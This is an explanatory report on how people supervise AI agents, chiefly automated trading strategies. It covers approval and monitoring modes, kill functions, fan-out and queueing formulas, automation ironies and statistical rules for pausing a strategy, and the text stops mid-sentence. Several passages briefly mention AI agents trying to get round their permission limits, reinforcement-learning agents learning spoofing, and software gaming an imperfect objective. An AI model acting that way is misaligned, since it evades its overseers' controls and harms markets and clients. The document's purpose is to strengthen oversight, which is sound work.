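# Human supervision of AI agents that act on a person's behalf, from automated trading to everyday work

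## What supervising an agent involves

Supervising an AI agent means watching it, adjusting it and deciding when to stop it. An *agent* is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal someone has given it, such as a coding assistant that edits files and runs tests, or a program that buys and sells shares. The *principal* is the person or firm the agent acts for. The principal sets the agent's *mandate*, which consists of its instructions, limits and permissions. The *supervisor* is the person who watches the agent and may intervene. Someone who lets an AI assistant book a flight is both principal and supervisor. When a bank uses an agent, the bank is the principal and the supervisor is usually an employee.

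Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, in which a person who takes on a task for someone else may have motives of their own and may act on them. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), says that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda of this kind. More often, the problem is that designers specify an imperfect objective, and the software scores well on it in a way they never wanted.

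Agents also lack what a colleague would pick up in the office. Unlike human employees, they have no tacit knowledge, according to Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, written for FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers. A fact, instruction or purpose that bears on an action is *missing context* if the supervisor knows it but the agent does not have it or does not use it. In a draft of June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international standard-setter for finance, suggested that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt their personnel controls accordingly, as TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reported. The FSB dropped the idea from its final guidance in October. It now stresses that agents reason differently from people and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways, according to a Greek report on the guidance, InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη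 έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026).

### Eight strategies, one working day

At a hypothetical trading firm, a supervisor is responsible for eight automated strategies. Most follow fixed rules that programmers wrote years ago, and a few use models that learn from data. All eight count as agents in this example.

| Strategy | What it does | What it holds at noon |
|---|---|---|
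| Currency market maker | Quotes prices at which it will buy and sell euros for dollars, and earns the gap | €12 million more than it wants |
| Bond market maker | Does the same in corporate bonds | Bonds that could take days to sell |
| Trend-follower | Buys stock-index futures when the index rises, sells when it falls | 500 futures contracts, worth €25 million |
| Pair trader | Buys one bank's shares and bets against another's when their prices drift apart | One half of a new pair, with the other half still to come |
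| Fund arbitrage | Trades an exchange-traded fund against the shares inside it | Fund units and an offsetting bet against the shares |
| Options seller | Sells options and hedges them with shares | Options whose hedge needs adjusting every few minutes |
| News trader | Buys and sells shares on a language model's scoring of headlines | Airline shares |
| Client buyer | Buys a large block of shares for a pension fund in small pieces | Half of the client's order |

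Her screen shows each strategy's positions, profit or loss, and *drawdown*, which is how far its value has fallen from its highest point. The trend-follower's account peaked at €10 million and now stands at €9.4 million, a drawdown of 6%. The screen also shows each strategy's *Sharpe ratio*, which is its average return above the risk-free rate (the rate on safe government debt), divided by the volatility of that return. A strategy that earns 6% a year above the risk-free rate, with volatility of 12%, has a ratio of 0.5.

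Before the market opens she checks yesterday's positions, the data feeds and the limits. At 10:40 the news trader buys the airline shares on a headline she recognises as a year-old story, republished by mistake. At 11:15 the trend-follower's losses set off an alert, and while she is reading it the pension fund's manager rings to say the fund may cut its order. For those few minutes nobody is watching the other strategies. Researchers use *fan-out* to mean the number of agents one person can supervise before some have to wait for attention.

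### Approving, watching and reviewing

Under *step-by-step approval*, the agent may not act until a person accepts each action. The supervisor must make a full judgement every time, at whatever pace the agent proposes actions. If each of the eight strategies proposed one order a minute, she would have seven and a half seconds per order, all day. A currency market maker may change its quotes many times a second, so she could not approve each one. The pension fund's purchase proceeds slowly enough that she could reasonably approve every block above €2 million.

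*Monitoring with intervention* lets the agent act freely while a person watches and can step in. The agent no longer waits for her, so when she is slow she loses money rather than time. She has to notice that something is off, work out which strategy is responsible and why, and choose a response before the loss grows. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring, and she may use all three in a day. She watches the market makers continuously around the open, checks the options seller every half hour, and, for the trend-follower's drawdown, relies on an alert that is useful only if someone has chosen its threshold well.

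In *after-the-fact review*, a person checks the work once it is done. The reviewer has no time pressure and can see patterns that no single order would reveal, but the money has already moved. Tomašev and colleagues class executing a financial trade and deleting a database as irreversible tasks, unlike drafting an email. The supervisor can sell the airline shares again, but only at the current price. Review is better suited to judging models. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, notes that even when nobody can explain a price forecast, anyone can later check whether it was accurate.

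Trading rules require firms to supervise their algorithms, but regulators do not expect a person to approve every action. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) called reliance on human approval of all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic". HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reported that Hong Kong's securities regulator wants controls that match an application's permissions and potential impact, and does not ask for approval of every output. The FSB's draft gave transactions above a set value as an example of what should need approval, and its final text asks firms to define the triggering conditions themselves. So in practice a supervisor approves a few large actions, watches the rest and reviews the record in the evening. How well this works depends largely on who decides which actions need approval, and on whether that person foresaw the dangerous ones.

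### From retuning to closing the positions

If the supervisor decides to intervene with the trend-follower, her options range from mild to severe. An option is more severe the more of the agent's work it takes away and the harder that work is to give back.

The mildest is to *retune* it, which means changing its settings, limits or instructions and letting it continue. She might make it respond to the last hour of prices instead of the last twenty minutes, so that it trades less often. If she has misread the fault, the strategy keeps losing money under the new settings.

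She can instead tighten a *hard limit*, a cap on size, price or loss that software outside the agent enforces and that the agent cannot change. With a cap of 500 contracts, the trend-follower can keep or reduce its position but cannot add to it. This works even when she doesn't know what is wrong. A cap below the present position needs more care, because badly designed software might block the sales needed to reduce the position.

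*Pausing* the strategy means stopping new actions temporarily, with the intention of restarting, while *taking it offline* means removing it from service until someone authorises its return. The two look identical on the screen when the strategy stops, but they differ in who decides on the restart and what that person must know first. The supervisor can end a pause herself when the market calms down. If she takes the strategy offline, someone else usually decides when to restart it, perhaps a risk manager who wants the cause fixed.

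The *kill function* is an emergency control that immediately cancels a trading system's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. Cancelling is necessary because an order sent five minutes earlier may still be at the exchange, where someone can trade against it after the strategy has stopped.

The last intervention is closing the positions, which means selling what the strategy bought and buying back what it sold. It is the most severe because the supervisor cannot reverse it. She can restart a paused strategy in a second, but to rebuild a position she has sold, she must pay the market price at that time. She normally pauses the strategy before closing its positions, because if she sells the 500 contracts while the trend-follower is still running, it may buy them again.

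### What a stop leaves behind

Of the supervisor's interventions, only closing a strategy's positions removes the risk of what it already owns. Suppose the trend-follower holds 500 contracts, and each gains €10 for every point the index rises and loses €10 for every point it falls. A one-point move is then worth €5,000. If the supervisor pauses the strategy at noon with the index at 5,000, and the index falls 60 points, or 1.2%, by two o'clock, the firm loses €300,000 during the pause.

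Stopping an agent can even raise the risk, because much of the trading in some strategies serves to limit it. The options seller adjusts its hedge every few minutes, so after a stop the hedge becomes out of date while the options remain in force. The pair trader has bought one bank's shares but not yet bet against the other's, so a pause leaves the firm with an unintended bet on one bank alone. The currency market maker can no longer reduce its surplus euros by offering buyers slightly better prices. The client buyer's risk lies in the shares it has not yet bought, because the pension fund pays more for the second half of its order if the price rises during the pause.

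Closing positions also costs money. Selling 500 contracts in a hurry pushes the price down, and if the supervisor gets on average four points less than the price on her screen, the firm takes a certain loss of €20,000 to avoid a larger one that may never come. There might be no buyer that afternoon for the bond market maker's holdings. So a supervisor who stops the software must always decide who will look after the positions and how. She may have to do the software's work by hand, following a strategy she did not write.

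### From signal to order

Where a person can step in depends on how a trading system works inside. FMSB's illustrative case, a dealer that streams buying and selling prices for currencies to clients and trading venues, closely resembles the currency market maker.

The chain starts when the system takes in market prices, the firm's own positions, news, central-bank documents and analysts' reports. A language model turns the text into a signal, such as a score for how optimistic the news is. Language models are slow by trading standards, so the dealer keeps their output several steps away from any client or venue. A supervisor who spots a false headline at this stage can cut off the feed that carried it and leave everything else running.

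Prediction models use these signals. Some forecast prices or client demand, while others compare the firm's positions with the risk it is willing to bear or estimate how far a trade would move the market. In FMSB's case, the models update themselves on live data during the day, so the model in use by the afternoon may differ from the one tested beforehand. To correct a problem at this stage, the supervisor goes back to an earlier version or to a simpler model.

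The trading logic then turns predictions into orders that specify how much to trade, where and when. The dealer uses reinforcement learning here, in which software improves by trial and reward, to time its trades and shift the prices it shows to clients. Retuning mostly happens at this stage. The supervisor can widen the gap between buying and selling prices, cut the size on offer, or pause the strategy.

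An order must pass hard limits before it reaches the market. These include caps on position and order size and a band of permitted prices, and FMSB emphasises that they sit outside the AI layer and work independently of it. The separation matters because AI agents may try to get round the limits on their permissions. Ron Minsky, co-head of technology at the trading firm Jane Street, has described agents that do this as a serious security problem, according to Báo Mới's *AI trong ngành tài chính*, a Vietnamese report on AI in British finance. A supervisor can tighten the limits or use the kill function whatever state the models are in. Once a trade is completed, all she can do about it is make another one.

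Hard limits check orders one at a time, and an order can pass every check and still be part of something harmful. FMSB gives two hypothetical examples involving reinforcement-learning agents that make markets in corporate bonds. An agent might learn, without being designed to, that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them helps its real orders on the other side to trade. This is spoofing, a form of market manipulation. An agent might also mistake a price move that it caused for a new signal and push the price further. Because of such risks, FMSB wants separate "detective controls", which look for suspicious patterns across many orders, and the supervisor cannot treat an absence of limit breaches as proof that nothing is wrong.

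Step-by-step approval can also disappear without any change to the models. In another of FMSB's cases, a system reads a firm's notes on a client and recommends a worse price because the client has been trading less. Sometimes the recommendation goes to a salesperson, who can reject it. In other cases it goes straight to the pricing engine without anyone approving it.

### How far AI has entered the chain

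FMSB based its February 2026 account on discussions with practitioners among its members. It found AI mostly in small modules of larger systems, where it estimates how easily a security will trade, recommends where to send an order, or forecasts prices. In a typical use, an execution algorithm like the client buyer takes price and volume forecasts from an AI model, then splits and schedules the order by ordinary rules. FMSB observed no fully autonomous trading systems, and it understood that nobody was using generative AI directly to trade.

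The review calls for some caution because FMSB gives no count of firms or systems, and its members stand to benefit from its further conclusion that AI in trading does not clearly need its own rules. "Full autonomy" is also a demanding standard. FMSB notes that many firms rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions, but a strategy can trade all day without a human touching an order and still fall short of full autonomy because a trader can stop it. This may reconcile the review with Euromoney's *Foreign exchange*, which describes "fully autonomous trading algos" at the Dutch bank ING.

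Later evidence mostly supports this. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, judged in *AI in Capital Markets* (April 2026) that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was "not widespread". Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but her source was the FMSB review, so her remark is not independent evidence.

The best numbers come from a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published on 26 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 80% of the firms surveyed had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to take high-impact steps such as executing trades or initiating payments, even counting planned deployments. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that such detailed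 findings generally rest on 105 full responses, of which 2% would be about two firms, and that they describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. Because the respondents come from all of financial services, the survey is a weak guide to specialist trading houses. However, Báo Mới reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater all forbid their AI agents to decide trades.

Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and their 78 local affiliates in July and August 2026. According to HK01, 30% of respondents already used agentic AI, a much smaller share than in the British survey, and another 25% were piloting it. The uses included some trading-related activities, with varying degrees of autonomy. Individual investors have gone further than most institutions. Some already let language-model agents trade with their money, and the American head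 of the broker Moomoo estimates in Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* that agents could execute about 20% of the broker's volume by the end of the year.

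## How many agents one person can supervise

The supervisor at the hypothetical trading firm has eight strategies to watch. Researchers who study teams of robots have a formula for whether that is too many. It builds on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's idea of *supervisory control*, in which a person gives a robot a goal, leaves it to work and steps in from time to time, rather than driving it directly with a joystick. Sheridan described a range of arrangements, from remote control to full autonomy, where the person sets only very general goals. Because supervision is intermittent, a person can attend to one agent while the others work alone.

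### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built the formula from two times. *Neglect time* is how long an agent can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. *Interaction time* is how long a person needs to bring it back up. It includes choosing which agent to attend to, understanding its situation, planning what to do and giving the instruction. One agent takes up a share of the person's time equal to interaction time divided by the sum of both times, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

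fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each strategy runs for 60 minutes before it raises an alert or question that needs the supervisor, and each one takes her 6 minutes to handle. Fan-out is then 60/6 + 1 = 11, because ten strategies can run alone while she deals with the eleventh. By this estimate, she could supervise three more than she does now.

The acceptable minimum is a choice, however. A firm that tolerates a 10% drawdown gets a longer neglect time, and so a higher fan-out, from the same software than one that tolerates 5%. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that a robot can be left alone for longer if it moves more slowly. Similarly, a trend-follower that trades once a day needs less attention, but it may earn less.

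In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested the idea on people who steered simulated robots through mazes in races with cash prizes. Each person had 18 robots and ten targets to find. The controls were always the same, but some types of robot were better at getting round obstacles. If the formula is right, better robots should raise fan-out while the effort per interaction, calculated from the results, stays constant. In the first race, the average number of robots at work rose from 1.5 with the simplest type to 5.1 with robots that planned a route, and the calculated effort barely changed.

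Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it got stuck. The resulting times were too long, because in practice people stepped in earlier, when they saw trouble coming or did not trust the robot. Effort per robot also rose with the number of robots. When slower robots let people run 4.4 at a time instead of 1.6, each robot took about 40% more effort, which the researchers attributed to monitoring and switching. A firm that tests one agent alone and puts the result into the formula will therefore overestimate how many agents one person can supervise.

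### Adding the time agents spend waiting

The formula also leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added it:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An agent may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, or because she has not noticed that it needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of wait in an experiment where 12 people, most of them with military or pilot training, each oversaw four simulated drones. Drones waited 35 seconds on average when the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when she had not noticed the problem. Including these waits cut the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software that supported the operator.

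The 36% cut came with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version warned of busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them, but its users became so absorbed in smoothing out the future schedule that they lost track of what the drones were doing. The exact percentages are unreliable because only three people used each version. The gap between the two kinds of wait is more informative, since it suggests that most of the delay would remain even with a faster supervisor.

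### Eight agents and one queue

Queueing theory can estimate the part of the wait that comes from a busy supervisor. Suppose the eight strategies keep running after they call, so that each calls once an hour on average whether or not she has answered the last call. Eight calls of 6 minutes take 48 minutes, so she is busy 80% of the time. If the calls come at random moments, a standard formula gives the average wait. *Queue & AI* (2026), a model of organisations in which people check AI output, splits it into three factors:

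average wait = busy share / (1 − busy share) × variability factor × average length of a call

With a busy share of 0.8, the first factor is 4. If most calls are short and a few are long, in the pattern that simple queue models assume, the variability factor is 1 and the average wait is 4 × 1 × 6 = 24 minutes. If every call took exactly 6 minutes, the variability factor would be one half and the average wait would be 12 minutes.

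| Agents | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 4 minutes |
| 6 | 60% | 9 minutes |
| 7 | 70% | 14 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 24 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 54 minutes |
| 10 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The original formula allowed eleven agents because it started each agent's hour only after that agent's previous call ended. This supervisor cannot handle that many. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, which would limit this supervisor to seven agents.

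With a 24-minute wait, the corrected fan-out falls to 60/(6 + 24) + 1 = 3, but three agents would produce a shorter wait. The wait used in the formula matches the wait produced by the queue at between five and six agents, about half the original eleven.

If each strategy paused after calling her until she answered, it could make no further calls, and the average wait for eight strategies would fall to about six and a half minutes.

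The average wait in this queue is 24 minutes, but individual waits vary widely. A fifth of calls get an immediate answer and half get one within 14 minutes, while about one in nine waits more than an hour and one in 25 more than an hour and a half. Over an eight-hour day with 64 calls, roughly seven wait more than an hour. Most of those might be harmless questions. But if a call comes from the trend-follower while it is losing €2,500 a minute, as in the earlier example of a falling index, a 24-minute wait costs €60,000 and a 90-minute wait €225,000. The average doesn't show which strategy's calls waited longest.

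*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, counts human oversight as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone can still undo the action without mounting costs. This test is useful but too lenient. If the supervisor has 30 minutes to reverse a trade, an average wait of 24 minutes passes, even though 29% of calls wait longer than 30 minutes. A better test would set a target for the share of calls answered in time.

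When two supervisors jointly cover sixteen strategies, each is still busy 80% of the time, but the average wait falls to about 11 minutes because one can often take a call while the other is occupied. However, each supervisor then has to understand all sixteen strategies.

### Calls that cluster and failures that make no call

The assumption that calls come at random fails badly in trading, because a sharp fall in the share index can set off alerts from the trend-follower, the options seller, the pair trader and the fund arbitrage within the same minute. If all eight strategies call at once, the last waits 42 minutes even if the supervisor is otherwise free. If the fall also makes each strategy call every 20 minutes instead of every hour, 24 calls arrive per hour and she can answer only ten. The backlog then grows by 14 calls an hour until the market calms down. A firm that staffs for an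 ordinary day will therefore have too few supervisors when losses are largest.

Switching between agents also takes time. Olsen and Goodrich thought that the effort of understanding a robot's situation after switching to it was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots. They expected this to be harder with different kinds of robots, because the user must also remember what each one can do. The eight strategies differ in what they trade and how, so the same difficulty applies to them. If switching added 90 seconds to each call, eight agents would fill the supervisor's hour and the queue would grow without limit.

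A failure that sets off no alert never enters the queue. The news trader's airline purchase was one such failure, so the 24-minute average does not include it. The drones that waited longest were also those whose operators had not noticed a problem. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *ParallelPilot* that developers running several coding agents missed some that had stalled or needed input. With eight strategies, the supervisor has 12 minutes an hour outside calls, or 90 seconds per strategy, to look for problems that set off no alert.

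### Bainbridge's ironies

Both formulas also assume that the supervisor handles each call competently. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist, gave reasons to doubt this in *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about industrial process plants but includes some examples from aircraft cockpits.

She argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Takeovers therefore happen when something is already wrong and the operator must act in unusual ways. At that moment, the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

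But skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while one who is out of practice overshoots, corrects, and then cannot tell whether the plant or the corrections are at fault. Operators also learn how a process behaves by running it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge noted a concern that the supervisors of her day relied on skills they had gained through years of manual work and that their successors would never acquire.

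The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of what the system is doing. People who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who suddenly has to hedge the options seller's positions by hand doesn't have time to do this.

Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to detect these events, and someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Checking the machine's decisions is even harder. Firms automate decisions that software makes faster or better than a person, so the supervisor can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

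Better automation therefore gives operators less practice for the moments when they have to step in, and Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may require the most operator training. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to raise fan-out by making agents more reliable. If engineers improved the strategies until each needed attention every 60 hours instead of every 60 minutes, fan-out would rise from 11 to 601. A supervisor with 601 strategies would be as busy as before, but she would deal with each one only about every eighth working day.

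Bainbridge offered several remedies. If stopping a process is simple and inexpensive, the machine should shut itself down. That suits the news trader better than the options seller, whose hedge goes out of date after a stop. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. Hard limits in trading follow the same reasoning. To keep skills alive, she suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She wanted training to cover general strategies too, because a simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has imagined. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because when a machine keeps compensating for a fault, operators may not notice it until it is beyond control.

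Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, are less hopeful. They see irony in the usual remedies too, because training, procedures, design and further automation may each worsen the problem they were meant to reduce.

Today's AI agents may fail often enough to keep their supervisors in practice. Bainbridge accepted that operators who face frequent alarms get plenty of experience in their normal work. But supervisors lose this practice as the agents improve, and practice on small faults may prepare them poorly for a rare large one. Her paper is a short argument with few figures, so studies of actual jobs are needed to show how quickly people who supervise software lose their skills.

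### Deciding which agent gets attention

A supervisor who cannot attend to everything needs a way to choose what to look at next. Olsen and Goodrich considered showing her each robot in turn, which saves her from choosing but makes urgent cases wait. Letting her choose from a summary leads to better choices, but takes longer as the number of robots grows. Software can also send her to whichever robot seems to need her most, but this works only if the software measures need correctly. A robot with a broken wheel makes the least progress, so a ranking by progress would keep sending her back to it when she should abandon it. Similarly, a ranking by drawdown would keep sending the trading supervisor to the trend-follower and might never send her to the news trader.

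Many proposals rank agents by risk. Tomašev and colleagues use the idea of *span of control*, the number of workers one manager can manage effectively, and argue that critical tasks may justify closer oversight at higher cost. This assumes that someone can score the risks in advance. Even with perfect scores, a ranking may not be the best way to divide a supervisor's time. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled several agents that each lack a piece of information and share one person who can supply it. They proved that no rule that scores each agent separately is optimal. An agent with 20 minutes of other work can keep busy if its question waits 15 minutes, but will run out of work if the question waits 40. The length of the wait depends on the other questions in the queue.

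The paper's method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the optimum, and 18% to 31% below that of common rules for when to ask the person. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, that the odds of finding the information elsewhere are known, and that each agent can identify what information it lacks. The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because an agent can fail to detect that it needs to ask, as the news trader did with its headline.

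Escalation rules determine which actions a person reviews. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to show how sending every action to a reviewer could let more dangerous ones through than sending only some. The simulation included 125 deliberately difficult actions and assumed that the reviewer was perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews, then tired and grew steadily worse. When the reviewer received every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the software sent only 64% of actions. The result follows from the assumption about fatigue, which Turan did not test on people.

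Other proposals cap the reviewer's workload directly. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) limits total review time per period, for example to 100 hours a week for a group of examiners. An institution that instead admits cases by estimated length needs a safety margin for estimates that are too low. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sets a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk, and leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules. When the load exceeds the maximum, the firm must slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. These measures suit an office whose work can wait, but a trading firm that pauses agents in a falling market still holds their positions, and it can hardly find another trained supervisor within ten minutes.

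The same framework recommends planting known errors among approval requests to see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge considered a related idea, raising the machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, but rejected it because operators would stop trusting the machine. Planted errors may avoid this loss of trust if reviewers know about the tests and learn the results afterwards.

All these rules govern actions that reach the supervisor, so she needs to set aside separate time for silent failures. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) models a similar choice for researchers who use AI agents, and derives the best split between checking particular steps and overseeing the whole process. To use such a result, a firm would need to know how reliable each agent is at its own task, and undetected faults distort that estimate.

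Automated monitors are meant to find silent failures without using the supervisor's time. In some designs, AI systems argue for and against a claim while a person judges the arguments, and in others, a model scores each step of an agent's work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that step-by-step scoring does well in mathematics, where someone can verify each step, but that open-ended work often lacks such checks, and that it is too early to rank these methods for agents in real use. A monitor also helps only if it doesn't fail in the same cases as the agent. A monitor that read the same republished headline as the news trader, with no record of the original date, would probably have approved the purchase.

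### What the models can and cannot predict

The models are most useful for ruling out arrangements that can't work. If calls take up more hours than the supervisor has, a better ranking or a better screen won't clear the queue unless the calls become less frequent or shorter. The models also predict that waits grow slowly at first and then steeply as agents are added, so a supervisor who copes well with seven agents may fail with nine.

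The formulas cannot be used to determine how many strategies a particular trader can supervise. The measured times come from simulated robots and drones. Cummings and Mitchell offered their formula only as an upper limit and warned against applying specific results to other fields. A firm could log its own calls, but times recorded in a calm month would be of little use for predicting those in a crash. The formulas also treat a call as finished when the supervisor moves on, even if she has retuned the wrong strategy.

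Forecasts about better agents are even less certain. The fan-out formula lets the number of agents rise indefinitely as neglect time grows. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models human effort as proportional to the size of the task, because some share of the decisions always lies outside what the agent already knows. Both can be true, since the formula gives the number of agents a person can supervise and the model gives the human effort a task requires. Which matters more depends on why the agents need human attention. Better software could stop the news trader from buying on old headlines, but if the pension fund's manager rang to say that the fund might cut its order, someone would still have to decide what the client buyer should do.

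## When pausing an agent is the right decision

At 11:15 the trend-follower's losses set off an alert, and the supervisor at the hypothetical trading firm has to decide whether to stop the agent. Her screen would show the same falling line whether the losses came from a programming fault, a market unlike any the agent's designers tested, or ordinary bad luck.

### Three reasons to stop

In a *malfunction*, the software does something its designers never intended, such as sending every order twice. Only hard limits cap how fast the losses grow. In 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour. Waiting doesn't help, because there is no reason to expect the faulty orders to become profitable. Signs of a malfunction also tend to appear immediately, such as positions that don't match the intended trades or an order rate far above normal. These signs can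 appear without a loss, since a broken strategy can make money for a while. A supervisor who suspects a malfunction should therefore stop the agent first and investigate afterwards.

An agent can also work as intended in *conditions it wasn't built for*. Suppose a central bank suddenly fixes the exchange rate of a currency that the market maker quotes. The software still follows its rules, but they rely on price movements that no longer occur. The warning signs here are in the inputs, such as volatility or trading volume beyond anything in the test data. The strategy's record is weak evidence of how it will do next, so a long run of profits shouldn't reassure her. How quickly she must act depends on how much the strategy could lose before someone has examined the new conditions. Tightening the strategy's position limit gives her more time.

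Poor results are a reason to stop an agent only if they show that its strategy no longer works. Even when the software works correctly in a familiar market, a sound strategy regularly has losing periods, so a few bad months can't distinguish it from a failed one. The supervisor needs patience in this case, because stopping a sound strategy gives up its future gains.

### Weighing the loss against the gain forgone

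A simple rule covers both the urgent and the patient case:

pause if p × L > (1 − p) × G + C

Here p is the probability that the strategy has failed, L is the expected loss if it has failed and keeps running, G is the gain forgone if it is sound and she stops it, and C is the cost of closing its positions and reopening them later. The left side is the loss that she can expect to avoid by pausing, and the right side is what she can expect to pay. L and G cover the time until she can decide again. Solving for p gives the threshold:

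p > (G + C) / (L + G)

Suppose a strategy earns $1 million in an average year, or about $8 per minute of trading. The supervisor suspects that it is sending duplicate orders at a cost of $10,000 a minute, and she needs ten minutes to check. Then L is $100,000 and G is about $80. If the interruption costs $1,000, the threshold is 1,080 / 100,080, or about 1%, so she should stop the strategy even if she is 98% sure that nothing is wrong.

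Suppose the same strategy has no technical fault but is losing money. Its yearly results follow a normal distribution with a volatility of $1 million. On average, it earns $1 million a year if it is sound (a Sharpe ratio of 1) and loses $1 million a year if it has failed (a Sharpe ratio of −1). L and G are therefore both $1 million over the next year. With C at $0.1 million, the threshold is 1.1 / 2, or 55%.

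To find p, she needs a starting estimate and needs to know how strongly the results point to failure. A sound strategy of this kind loses money in 16% of years and a failed one in 84%, so a losing year is 5.3 times as likely if the strategy has failed. If her starting estimate is 10%, the odds of failure are 1 to 9. One losing year multiplies those odds by 5.3, which raises p to about 37%, and a second raises it to about 76%. By this rule, she keeps the strategy running after one losing year and stops it after two.

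Her decision depends heavily on her starting estimate. If she began at 30%, perhaps because similar strategies elsewhere had stopped working, a single losing year would raise p to 69% and she would stop. If she began at 10%, a year that ended $0.1 million down would raise p to only 12%, while a $2 million loss would raise it to 86%. She would cross the threshold once the total loss reached $1.2 million, however long that took. One losing day would raise p from 10% to just under 11%, because the strategy's average daily profit of $4,000 is small compared with its typical daily swing of $63,000.

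A failed strategy may earn nothing on average, in which case L is zero and the rule never favours a pause, even if she is certain that the strategy has failed. This is too lenient in one respect, because the rule uses only average returns, and most firms would rather not bear $1 million of volatility for no return. If the firm could instead earn $0.5 million a year by using the capital elsewhere, L and G would both be $0.5 million and the threshold would be 60%. Losing years would also be weaker evidence of failure, because a strategy that earns nothing on average still makes money in half of all years. Starting from 10%, three losing years in a row would raise p to 26%, 52% and 78%, so she would pause only after the third.

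However, the other use should offer a real gain. *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors* examined how 3,400 plan sponsors, the organisations behind pension plans, hired and fired investment firms between 1994 and 2003. When a sponsor replaced one firm with another, the fired firm's later excess returns were no different from the new firm's, so on average these sponsors paid the cost of switching and gained nothing.

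### Detecting a change with Page's CUSUM

The calculation above assumes that the strategy was either sound or failing from its first day. A strategy that works for years and then stops working is harder to detect, because its earlier profits offset the new losses. If it had earned $5 million before it failed, it would have to lose $6.2 million before the calculation reached 55%.

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, the *cumulative sum* or CUSUM, which keeps a running score of the evidence for failure and discards old successes. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set out the procedure:

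1. Start the score at zero.
2. After each result, work out how likely it would be from a failed strategy and from a sound one. Divide the first probability by the second and add the logarithm of the ratio to the score. A bad result raises the score and a good one lowers it.
3. If the score falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

In the worked example, the logarithm is minus twice the profit in millions of dollars. Suppose the threshold is 3.19. The strategy earns $0.3 million in the first quarter, and the score stays at zero. It loses $0.5 million in the second quarter, which raises the score to 1.0. A profit of $0.2 million lowers the score to 0.6, a loss of $0.9 million raises it to 2.4, and another loss of $0.5 million raises it to 3.4, which sets off the alarm. The strategy is then $1.7 million below its peak, and the score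 is twice that number. In this example, a CUSUM alarm at 3.19 is therefore the same as a drawdown limit of about $1.6 million.

The score and the drawdown differ if a failed strategy earns nothing. Each year then adds 0.5 minus that year's profit in millions to the score. If a strategy's value stays level, its score gradually rises while its drawdown stays the same.

A lower threshold catches failures sooner but raises more false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with 500 simulated observations from one distribution, followed by observations whose average is higher by a tenth of a standard deviation. That shift is too small to see by eye, but a fall of the same size in daily trading results would lower the yearly Sharpe ratio by about 1.6. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the shift after 60 observations. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but it would also have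 set off a false alarm at observation 112, before the shift.

Zhang, Rodosthenous and Hadjiliadis (2014), in *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem*, give exact formulas for continuous monitoring. With time in years, h for the threshold and d for the fall in the Sharpe ratio:

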